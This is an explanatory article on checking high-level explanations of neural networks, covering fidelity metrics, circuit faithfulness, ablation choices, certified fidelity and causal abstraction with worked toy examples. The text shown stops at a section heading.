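# Checking High-Level Explanations of Neural Networks: Fidelity and Structural Correspondence

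## What a high-level explanation of a network claims, and two ways to check it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers can read every number a network stores or calculates, but there are millions or billions of them, and a complete list explains very little. So researchers look for something simpler: an algorithm of a few steps, a small part of the network that produces most of its behavior, or a stand-in model with more readable parts. Any of these, when proposed as an account of the network, is called a high-level explanation, and it needs checking because it can be wrong.

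One check measures fidelity, which is how closely the explanation's outputs match the network's. Another check, for structural correspondence, is whether the explanation's parts, and the ways they affect one another, match parts of the network. The distinction is blurry in practice because several common tests change something inside the network and then measure only the output.

### Activations, weights and interventions

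A neural network is a calculation that runs in stages called layers. The input is a list of numbers, each layer turns the list it receives into a new list, and the last list is the output. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, and they depend on the input. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write the input as a₀ and the activations of layer k as aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁), with the final activations as the output. Each function fₖ depends on the network's weights, which are numbers set during training and then kept the same for every input. In the simplest kind of layer, each entry in the new list (a neuron) is a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, followed by a simple operation such as replacing a negative total with zero.

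The network in this full detail is the low-level model, and the simpler algorithm offered as its explanation is the high-level model. The two are easier to compare when described in the same terms, and Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables plus a rule for each variable that gives its value from the values of others. A network fits this description, with its activations as variables, and so does a five-line program.

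An intervention overrides one of those rules. The experimenter sets a variable to a chosen value, so that it no longer depends on anything upstream, and lets the rest of the calculation run as usual. In a network, this means overwriting an activation partway through the calculation. Researchers call this ablation when the new value is zero or an average over many inputs, and an interchange intervention, or activation patching, when the new value is the one the same activation takes on a different input.

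### What an explanation can claim

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) borrows a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr and illustrates it with a supermarket cash register. The register can be described by what it does (it adds), by the steps it follows (it works on decimal digits from the right and carries), and by its hardware (gears or silicon). Someone could correctly say that the register adds but be wrong about how it carries.

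Explanations of neural networks combine claims in much the same way. Suppose someone says that a language model picks a verb form by finding the subject of the sentence, working out whether it is singular or plural, and choosing the verb to match. They are claiming that singular subjects get singular verbs, which is a claim about outputs. They are also claiming that the model computes an intermediate quantity, the grammatical number of the subject, before choosing a verb. If they add that certain neurons hold this quantity, they are making a claim about location and need an alignment map, a function that specifies which activations stand for which variable of the high-level model. There is usually also an unstated claim that nothing else in the model affects the choice of verb.

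These claims need different evidence. Suppose a researcher can predict from the activations at some layer whether a chatbot will refuse a request. As Joshi and colleagues point out, this shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. An earlier layer might cause both the activations and the refusal. If the researcher overwrites the activations and refusals become more frequent, that is better evidence, because it shows that the layer can influence refusal under the test conditions. But the model might normally produce refusals in some other way.

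The claim that nothing else matters is the hardest to support, because it covers all the parts that nobody has described. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* centres its test on this claim. It treats a hypothesis as a list of activations that can be swapped for their values on other inputs without affecting behaviour, and the experimenter makes the swaps and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. Many studies leave the claim implicit. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, point out that a conclusion from activation patching depends on at least two assumptions: that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, and that patching does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. None of the ten papers they audited had a section stating such assumptions, and eight wholly or partly substituted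 a good validation score for them. Lin and Liu hand-picked the ten papers and say that the count does not measure how common the practice is.

### A network that adds three numbers

A toy case from Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, shows how far apart these claims can be. A network takes three whole numbers x, y and z, each between 0 and 9, and outputs their sum. It never makes a mistake. Here are two explanations of how it works:

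- It computes x + y, then adds z.
- It computes y + z, then adds x.

Both give the right output for all 1,000 possible inputs because (x + y) + z always equals x + (y + z), so more testing of this kind would be useless.

Suppose the researcher suspects that some location L inside the network holds the intermediate sum. They run the network on (4, 5, 7) and record the activation at L. Then they run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activation at L with the recorded one. If L holds x + y, the recorded activation stands for 4 + 5 = 9, the network adds the 3 from its current input, and the output is 12. If L holds y + z, the recorded activation stands for 5 + 7 = 12, the network adds the 1, and the output is 13. The two explanations therefore predict different outputs for this run, although they predict the same output for every ordinary run.

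Some pairs of inputs can't distinguish the two explanations. Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate the operation with (4, 5, 6) instead of (4, 5, 7), and both explanations then predict 12 (9 + 3 and 1 + 11). In general, if the recorded activation comes from (x′, y′, z′), the explanations predict x′ + y′ + z and x + y′ + z′, which are equal whenever x′ − x equals z′ − z. This is true of about 7% of randomly chosen pairs. The full test in the 2021 paper covers every pair, so it would detect the difference, but a researcher who tried only a few swaps might miss it.

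Other outcomes are possible too. The output after the swap from (4, 5, 7) into (1, 2, 3) depends on what L carries, assuming that the network gets the remaining numbers by some other route:

| What location L carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |
| x alone, or y alone | 9 |
| z alone | 10 |
| x + y | 12 |
| y + z, or x + z | 13 |
| x + y + z | 16 |

An output of 13 rules out x + y at this location, but it does not establish y + z, because x + z would also give 13. A swap from (4, 6, 7) would distinguish these two, since y + z would give 14 and x + z would give 13. A single swap mostly eliminates candidates, and evidence for any one of them accumulates over many swaps.

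Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the network's outputs or activations over a stated set of inputs or interventions. Both explanations of the adding network have perfect fidelity over ordinary inputs. Structural correspondence holds when there is an alignment map under which the explanation's variables, and the causal relations between them, match those inside the network. The explanation that starts with x + y has structural correspondence if every swap at L produces x′ + y′ + z and swaps at some other location have the effect that swapping z should have.

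But the researcher decided between 12 and 13 by reading the network's output, after an intervention that could be chosen only with a hypothesis about the network's structure. The standard score for such tests is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. It is both a fidelity score and a test of structure. In a post that retells the adding example, the Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can be perfectly accurate on ordinary inputs and still get a less than perfect score on this test.

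Both explanations can also fail. For example, a network might have three hidden neurons that hold x + y, y + z and x + z, and an output equal to half their total. This network always adds correctly, and inspecting its first neuron would reveal exactly x + y. But if a researcher takes that neuron's value from a run on (4, 5, 7) and inserts it during a run on (1, 2, 3), the output is (9 + 5 + 4) / 2 = 9, where the explanation predicted 12. The same swap at the neuron for y + z gives 9.5 instead of the predicted 13. The network contains both sums but does not use them as either explanation describes. This result assumes an alignment map that pairs each intermediate sum with a single neuron. If the map may pair variables with weighted combinations of the three neurons, both explanations pass. A finding of structural correspondence therefore always depends on the kinds of map the researcher allows.

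### What "faithfulness" refers to

Much of the literature discusses all this under the heading of faithfulness, and the word has at least three uses.

The term "faithfulness" is most commonly applied to circuits. A circuit is a subnetwork that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) calls a circuit faithful if one can ablate everything outside it without changing the model's performance on the task. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, similarly define faithfulness as how well a circuit preserves the model's outputs when the computation around it is replaced. Circuit faithfulness in this sense measures fidelity, but under somewhat artificial conditions because, as Geng and colleagues stress, the parts inside the circuit receive inputs that they would not receive in the intact model.

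Other papers use "faithfulness" to mean sameness of mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, discusses replacement models, which are copies of a network with some components replaced by more readable approximations. A replacement model is mechanistically faithful if it computes its outputs by the same steps as the original. Olah illustrates the distinction between output and mechanism with sorting algorithms, which all return the same sorted list but get there by different steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the same distinction between "behavioural" and "explanatory" faithfulness. They define explanatory faithfulness by how closely the intermediate activations given by the explanation match those of the network.

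However, matching activations may not be enough. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build replacement models that include correction terms for one particular prompt. These terms make every activation and output on that prompt match the original exactly, but they caution that the mechanisms may still differ. To test for this, they perturb both models and compare the responses. They liken the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but becomes less accurate away from it.

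A stricter use of the word concerns the parts that an explanation leaves out. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a network's weights into thousands of small components and, for each input, pick out the few that the output depends on. They then require that removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. Suppose that one left-out component adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so an explanation that ignores them passes the usual test of circuit faithfulness. It fails the stricter test, because removing only one shifts the output by 5. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) explains that without the stricter rule, the components could have nothing to do with the network's actual mechanisms.

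Bushnaq and colleagues applied this demanding standard to a language model with 67 million parameters, using an automated search for the most damaging combination of removals. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25.3 after 160. They acknowledge that the decomposition does not withstand a search that long, but they doubt that complete robustness would be desirable. They call their requirement "mechanistic faithfulness", but Olah uses that term for sameness of mechanism. Their term "parameter-faithful" means only that the components add up to the network's weights.

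### Why matching outputs can mislead

When two explanations of a network agree on everything anyone has tested, it still matters which is right, because people want explanations largely to predict what will happen on untested inputs. This problem has already come up in research. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recount a case in which two teams analysed the same algorithmic task and produced contradictory explanations of the same model, both of which looked valid.

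Suppose the neuron that holds the intermediate sum in the adding network cannot go above 15. When x, y and z are all 7 or less, no intermediate sum exceeds 14, so a network that starts with x + y gives the same outputs as one that starts with y + z on all 512 inputs. On (9, 9, 1), the network that starts with x + y reaches 18, can only store 15, and outputs 16. The network that starts with y + z stores 10 and correctly outputs 19. A researcher who compared outputs only on small numbers could not tell which network they had, but the swap from (4, 5, 7) into (1, 2, 3) would distinguish the two.

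Testing on a single input is even less reliable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit may compute a vastly different function from the full model and happen to agree with it on that input.

Trying more inputs can help distinguish between explanations, but it may not show which is best. *How Far Can Observation Take Us?* describes an experiment with a tiny network trained to compute XOR, a function of two binary inputs that returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The network has two hidden layers of two neurons each, which is small enough to list every possible subcircuit. Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs, so the experiment also tested them on noisy inputs and on values far outside the usual range, such as (0, 10). When the network's training data included noise, the best two subcircuits remained hard to tell apart.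 When the training data included almost no noise, the subcircuits behaved very differently away from the four original inputs, but one did better under noise and another did better on the distant inputs. The experiment shows that such ties can occur even when a researcher can check every candidate, though a single toy network cannot show how often they occur in large models.

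## How fidelity is measured

Some fidelity measures are much easier to satisfy than others. The easiest compares only final answers. Stricter measures compare probabilities, activations inside the network, or the effects of deleting parts of the input. Research on circuits mostly uses a measure that disables parts of the network itself. This order is approximate, because an explanation can do well on a strict measure and poorly on an easier one.

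### Outputs and activations

The simplest measure is the share of inputs on which the explanation gives the same answer as the network. Comparing their error rates isn't enough, because they can make mistakes on different inputs. If each answers 90 of 100 inputs correctly, they could still disagree on as many as 20.

Other averages can also hide disagreements. Causal scrubbing compares the network's average loss, which rises as predictions get worse, before and after the experimenter swaps activations. According to *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, a false hypothesis can pass this test because errors cancel. Redwood Research chose averages deliberately, because matching the network on each input would also require explaining its noise, and even a network with random, untrained weights produces a lot of noise.

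Counting matching answers also ignores confidence. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a network gives "are" a probability of 0.9 and "is" a probability of 0.1, while an explanation gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both choose "are", so they agree. KL divergence picks up the difference. For each outcome, it takes the logarithm of the network's probability divided by the explanation's, then averages these logarithms using the network's probabilities as weights:

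KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226

KL divergence has no upper limit, and it penalizes overconfidence. An explanation that gave "are" 0.999 would score 0.367, worse than the less confident explanation. The order also matters, and swapping the network and the explanation in the first example gives 0.311. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* notes that KL divergence suits any task, whereas many other scores depend on a contrast between particular answers.

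Some explanations also predict activations, and researchers can check these directly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the usual formula for the share of variance that a reconstruction leaves unexplained:

unexplained variance = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the true activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the mean activation. If a neuron takes the values 2, 4 and 6 on three inputs and the reconstruction gives 2, 5 and 6, the squared errors sum to 1 and the squared distances from the mean sum to 8, so the reconstruction leaves 12.5% of the variance unexplained.

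A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the network would behave the same way with the reconstruction in place. If the output depends on only the first of two activations, an error of 5 in the second is harmless, but an error of 0.5 in the first is not. Researchers therefore often insert the reconstruction into the network and measure the loss. If the loss is 3.0 normally, 5.0 with the activations ablated and 3.2 with the reconstruction, the reconstruction recovers (5.0 − 3.2) / (5.0 − 3.0) = 90% of the loss.

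### Agreement on which inputs matter

Two models can give the same answer while relying on different parts of the input. One way to detect this is to delete each sentence of the prompt separately and measure how far the answer shifts. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study whether findings about open models carry over to closed ones. Many widely used language models are closed, so outsiders can send them text but can't read their activations, and researchers often study an open model instead.

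The team, based at Meta, compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main results come from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each of 3,270 prompts they computed a model's log-odds, which is the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other. Closed models can take part because some of them report log-probabilities for their likeliest next words. The team then compared pairs of models in three ways:

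- Prediction fidelity compares the two models' log-odds across prompts.
- Attribution fidelity compares how much the log-odds change when the experimenter deletes a given sentence.
- Mechanistic fidelity compares internal quantities, and is possible only for open models. These include attention weights, which set how much each word draws on the others, and the size and direction of the shift that a deletion causes in the last layer's activations.

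Each score is an r², the share of the variation in one model's values that a linear function of the other model's values explains. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no linear relation. Scale doesn't affect it, so a surrogate whose log-odds were always half the target's would score 1.

Across all pairs, median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and median attribution fidelity was 0.451. Shuffled attributions gave 0.175 and repeated runs gave at least 0.913, so 0.451 is well above chance but still far below what the method can detect. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered attribution fidelity to 0.168.

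Median agreement among the open models differed across the internal measures. It was 0.904 for attention weights and 0.843 for the size of the shift after a deletion, but only 0.201 for how closely the shift lined up with the direction that separates the two answers. Apart from a small rescaling effect, only movement along that direction changes the log-odds. So a deletion shifted the models by similar amounts but in different ways. One model's attention weights accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions, so they were close to useless for predicting which sentences the other model relied on.

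It would be easy to conclude that models agree on answers far more than on reasons. But part of the gap comes from pooling the prompts. Questions whose correct answer is "true" form one cluster of log-odds and those whose answer is "false" form another, and two models that merely put questions in the right cluster will correlate well. Deletions compare a prompt with itself, so the difference between clusters cancels out. Chlenski and colleagues therefore separated the prompts:

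| BoolQ prompts included | Median prediction fidelity | Median attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| One correct answer only, both models right | about 0.2 | 0.51 to 0.56 |

The gap nearly disappears within one kind of question, and it reverses on questions both models answer correctly. The last row uses a rather selective sample, and the team offers it only as a diagnostic. Still, the safest reading is that high prediction fidelity on mixed questions mostly shows that two models answer the same questions correctly, and is weak evidence about anything more detailed.

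A surrogate can also work better on some prompts than it does on average. The team used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of the passage most influenced GPT-4o. On the one-third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the guess was right 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for a count of overlapping words. On the other prompts, it was right 47% of the time.

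The study covers only classification tasks and leaves out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which do not give users log-probabilities. Deleting a sentence can also produce an unnatural prompt. More basically, the deletions change the input and not the network, so two models with identical attributions could still reach the same answer from the same evidence by different steps.

### Ablating everything outside a circuit

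Circuit faithfulness involves changes inside the network. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* pairs each ordinary, or clean, input with a corrupted one that calls for a different answer, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". The experimenter runs the network on the clean input, but every connection outside the circuit carries the activation from the corrupted run. If the circuit really does the work, the network should still prefer "are". The score is

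(m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's performance, b is the whole network's performance on clean inputs and b′ is its performance on corrupted ones. Suppose that performance is the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is", and that (to invent some numbers) b = 0.80, b′ = −0.60 and m = 0.59. The score is then (0.59 + 0.60) / (0.80 + 0.60) = 0.85. This happens to be the level that *Have Faith in Faithfulness* aimed for, using 1–2% of the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that much of this research relies on.

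The score can go above 1 or below 0, so it isn't a true percentage. With m = 0.94 it would be 1.10, which can happen when a circuit leaves out components that normally work against the right answer. If b and b′ are close together, the division magnifies small differences. For example, b = 0.05, b′ = 0.03 and m = 0.09 give a score of 3. Barez and colleagues warn about both problems and point to a newer variant that stays between 0 and 1. Redwood Research says that its own similar score, the percentage of loss recovered, means little as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparison.

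The fidelity score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing. For example, a network might favor the right answer by 4 units on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit favors it by 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 89%. Dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging gives 138%, because the second prompt's score is 200%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports real prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

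A circuit with a good faithfulness score is enough to produce the behaviour under these conditions, but the rest of the network might also be able to produce it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore adds a completeness score, which measures how much performance survives when the experimenter ablates the circuit itself. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

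### What to put in place of an activation

An ablated component still has to send something to the rest of the network. The usual replacements are zero, the activation's average (mean ablation) and its value on another input (resampling ablation). These choices can have very different effects. Imagine a component that outputs 11 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 9 when it is singular. The next component subtracts 10, and a positive result favours "are" while a negative one favours "is". If the two kinds of sentence are equally common, ablating the first component on a sentence with a plural subject gives:

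| Replacement | Value inserted | After subtracting 10 | Effect on the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1 | Favours "are" |
| Zero | 0 | −10 | Favours "is" ten times too strongly |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | No preference |
| Resampled from a random sentence | 9 or 11 | −1 or 1 | Favours "is" half the time |
| Resampled from a singular sentence | 9 | −1 | Favours "is" |

Zero is not a neutral value here, because it removes the 10 common to every sentence along with the difference between singular and plural. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral in general. The mean and the resampled values keep what is constant and remove or scramble only what varies. According to Miller and colleagues, this lets researchers isolate a narrow task while leaving things like general grammar processing in place.

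Redwood Research also objects to replacing a component's output with its mean. In the example above, the component never outputs 10 in normal use, and training did not determine how the network responds to that value. Mean ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. Redwood Research imagines a model that normally uses modules M1 and M2 but has learned to use M3 when M2 outputs zero. If M2's average output is zero, mean ablation makes the model switch to M3, and M2 appears to do nothing. Resampling would keep M2 active but give it the wrong output, so performance would drop.

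Some papers accept the objections to mean ablation but use it anyway. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that its circuits passed mean ablation much more easily than causal-scrubbing-style resampling, but argues that the loss of rigour is tolerable. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* says the two would probably give similar results in practice.

The evidence suggests that fidelity scores often depend on how they are measured. Miller and colleagues retested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the name Mary. Its discoverers had reported that it recovers 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Ablating with resampled activations instead of average ones lowered the score. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised it, to a median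 well over 100% in one version of the test. Seven earlier circuit studies they reviewed had each used a different procedure.

Later work has found similar effects elsewhere. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to find backup components, which take over when others fail, by ranking components by the effect of ablating each one alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, instead of only the connections the search had selected, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

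Some of these differences arise because the test doesn't match the claim. If a circuit consists of particular connections, the test should keep only those connections. But the choice of replacement value often has no right answer, as Miller and colleagues show with a tiny network that other researchers had compiled from a program. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection looks unnecessary under resampling, which leaves that information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the behaviour the researcher wants to explain, and a faithfulness score means little until the researcher has decided that.

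### What a sampled score can guarantee

Researchers usually calculate fidelity as the average score on a sample of a few hundred or a few thousand tests, often without reporting how far that average might be from the value that unlimited testing would give. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) supplies margins of error. The researcher first declares a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions, and how to score each test from 0 to 1. The researcher then uses the sample to estimate the average score over those two distributions.

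If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the sample average is within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this margin is 0.043. Narrowing it to 0.01 would take about 18,400 tests.

Researchers tend to watch the results come in and stop when the number looks good, which makes them more likely to be misled by a lucky streak. Asiaee solves this with a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each test. There is at least a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true average, so the researcher can stop at any time. The simplest version spreads the 5% allowance for error over all possible stopping points, which widens the margin after 1,000 tests to 0.095.

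A tighter version uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value of the true average, a bettor starts with 1 unit of money and wagers on whether the next scores will fall above or below that value. If the candidate is correct, the game is fair, and the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. If the bettor reaches 20, the researcher can therefore discard the candidate. This method needs few tests when scores vary little. For a 13-component version of the name-completing circuit in GPT-2 small, Asiaee needed 102 tests, compared with 1,875 for the simpler method, to certify that restoring the circuit's activations recovers at least 90% of the behaviour on average.

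Researchers can also run more tests where they suspect an explanation fails, and avoid distorting the score by giving each of those results less weight. If a type of intervention makes up 10% of the declared distribution but 40% of the tests, each of its results gets a weight of one quarter. In Asiaee's experiments, adapting the sampling to earlier failures helped expose poor explanations but made good ones slower to certify.

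The guarantee covers only the declared distribution of interventions, because a sample supports conclusions only about the distribution it came from. Asiaee's tests on a network that recognises handwritten digits show how much the estimated fidelity can depend on that distribution. The explanation was a reduced network that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. Each test ran both networks on one image, replaced some of these neurons' activations with those from another image, and compared the answers, so the score was an interchange intervention accuracy. With a 10% chance of swapping each neuron, the estimated fidelity was 0.990, and certifying a fidelity of at least 0.90 took 64 tests. With a 50% chance, the estimate was 0.689. Both estimates are sound, and researchers can't use statistics to decide which kind of swap they should care about.

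An explanation with a high certified average can also fail systematically. If it fails on every intervention of a certain type, and that type makes up one in 200 of the distribution, its fidelity can still be 0.995. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) avoids averages by proving that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the network's at every point in a continuous region of inputs, but only for one fixed choice of replacement activations. Asiaee states explicitly that certification concerns estimating a score and leaves open whether the explanation captures the network's causal structure.

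### What fidelity does well

Measuring fidelity takes little compute, because comparing outputs requires only running the network. Even a certified score may take only a hundred or so runs. Fidelity is also scored on a scale, so a researcher can tell whether a revision improved an explanation that is still imperfect. The same test can compare a hand-drawn circuit, an automatically discovered one and a replacement component such as a transcoder, provided that everyone uses the same inputs and the same kind of ablation, although the explanation with the highest score is not always the best.

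Fidelity is particularly good for exposing explanations that leave out something the behaviour depends on. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* provides a clear example by examining how a small language model continues repeated text. After "Mr. Dursley" has appeared once, the model can complete "Mrs. Durs" with "ley". The standard account involves two kinds of attention head, which are components that move information between positions in the text. The first kind records, at each word fragment, which fragment came before it. The second kind, an induction head, finds the fragment that followed "urs" last time and copies it.

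To test an account of how induction heads work, the experimenters replaced the heads' inputs with inputs from a different text wherever the account implied that the originals didn't matter. They then measured how much of the heads' contribution to the model's performance survived. Under the standard account, 35% did. The structural hypothesis determined which activations they replaced, but they calculated the score only from the model's predictions.

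The experimenters also tested the account's claims separately. The claim about what the induction heads copy scored 90%, but the claim about how they represent the fragment they are searching for scored only 51%. The experimenters then added pathways that the account had left out. Allowing for the average behaviour of the other first-layer heads raised the overall score to 62%, and including the last three positions in the text raised it to 76%. Several first-layer heads turned out to look for earlier copies of the current fragment. Leaving those heads and the one that marks preceding fragments untouched raised the score to 91%. That version made few claims about what the heads were doing, so the experimenters replaced it with a more specific one, which scored 86%.

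## How structural correspondence is defined and tested

An explanation with three variables has no parts in common with a network of thousands of activations, so claiming that their structures match requires a definition of matching. The theory of causal abstraction defines it in terms of interventions. Roughly, the two match if changing something inside the network and then describing the result in the explanation's terms gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the explanation. The practical tests check weaker versions of this condition, and a hypothesis can pass one test and fail another.

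### Exact transformations and constructive abstractions

The definition treats both the network and the explanation as causal models. Running a causal model means applying its rules in order, starting from the inputs, until every variable has a value.

Two translations connect the levels. One, written τ, converts a complete set of activations into values for the high-level variables. The other, written ω, converts an intervention on the network into an intervention on the high-level model. The high-level model H is an exact transformation of the low-level model L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

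τ(Run(L under i)) = Run(H under ω(i))

Mathematicians usually draw this equation as a square. The left side has an intervention on the network at the top and the resulting activations at the bottom. The right side has the matching intervention on the high-level model at the top and the resulting values at the bottom. Running the network and then translating the activations leads from the top left to the bottom right, and so does translating the intervention and then running the high-level model. The square commutes if both routes always give the same values for the intermediate variables as well as the output.

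This condition is quite permissive. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The variable B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, B₂ is 1 if the last two are equal, and the output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. A second circuit also computes B₁, but computes C in one step from all four inputs. It has no variable for B₂, though B₂ can be worked out because it is 1 exactly when B₁ equals C. The first circuit still counts as an exact transformation of the second, but simple interventions on the first become complicated in the second. For example, setting B₁ to 0 in the first circuit corresponds to rewriting more than one rule in the second.

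A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation in which each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. The groups do not overlap, and a separate map for each group converts its activations into a value of the corresponding high-level variable. Some low-level variables may belong to no group. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proves that any constructive abstraction can be broken down into three operations: ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values that the high-level model does not distinguish.

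Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that exact transformations, constructive abstractions and several related notions all have the form of the same commuting square. They also propose a stricter version in which each rule of the high-level model must individually match a piece of the network. They leave open how often typical examples would satisfy it.

### A network that compares two pairs

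Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a small neural network that has the equality circuit as a constructive abstraction. It takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and uses the ReLU operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its first hidden layer has four neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Its next layer also has four:

- g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) and g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
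- g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and g₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

The output is y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄).

The sum h₁ + h₂ is 0 when the first pair is equal and 1 when it isn't, and h₃ + h₄ does the same for the last pair. If exactly one pair is unequal, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If both are unequal, the total is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. If both are equal, the output is also 0. So the output is nonzero only when the two checks disagree. The last two weights must be negative, because with +0.99 two unequal pairs would give 1.98, a nonzero output even though the checks agree.

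The grouping assigns h₁ and h₂ to B₁, which is 1 when their activations are equal. It assigns h₃ and h₄ to B₂, which is defined in the same way. The output y corresponds to C, which is 1 when y is 0 or less. The four g neurons belong to no group.

Here is one interchange intervention. The input that the network is processing, called the base, is (0, 0, 1, 0). The input that supplies the replacement activations, called the source, is (1, 0, 0, 0). The experimenter replaces h₁ and h₂:

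| Run | h₁ to h₄ | g₁ to g₄ | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Base, with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The circuit predicts the same result. B₁ is 0 on the source input and B₂ is 0 on the base input, so the two are equal and C should be 1. Neither input gives an output of 1 in an ordinary run.

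The match can fail when the experimenter sets activations directly. Suppose the experimenter sets both h₁ and h₂ to 1 while the last pair is equal. The two activations are equal, so the map gives B₁ = 1 and the circuit predicts C = 1. But the network computes 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so C is 0. No input could produce this state, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. A constructive abstraction therefore defines the map only for activations that some real input produces.

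### Interchange intervention accuracy

The maps are known for the equality network because its weights were chosen by hand, but nobody knows them for a trained network. Interchange interventions don't require knowing the maps, because the activations of h₁ and h₂ on the source input should represent the value of B₁ on that same input. The researcher only has to propose the grouping, such as h₁ and h₂ for B₁, and can then make matching swaps in the network and the high-level model, as in the adding example. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the two outputs agree.

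The equality network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 combinations of base and source for B₁, another 256 for B₂, and 4,096 ways to replace both groups at once from two sources. All of these swaps succeed, so the IIA is 100%. A version by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues that uses three shapes instead of 0 and 1 already allows 531,441 double swaps, and for language models researchers have to test a sample of the possible swaps.

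A flawed hypothesis can still score fairly well. Suppose a researcher correctly guesses the algorithm and the layer but thinks h₁ alone holds B₁. Swapping only h₁ gives the predicted output in 176 of the 256 cases, or 69%. A swap with no effect would score 50%, because the base and the source agree about B₁ half the time.

IIA also connects fidelity to structural correspondence. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define approximate abstraction by three choices: how to compare two sets of high-level values, which interventions to sample, and how to summarise the results. IIA is the case in which the comparison is only whether the outputs are equal and the summary is an average. If the source is always the same input as the base, the swaps change nothing, and IIA becomes the ordinary rate of agreement between the explanation and the network, which is fidelity on normal inputs.

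### Learning a rotation of the activations

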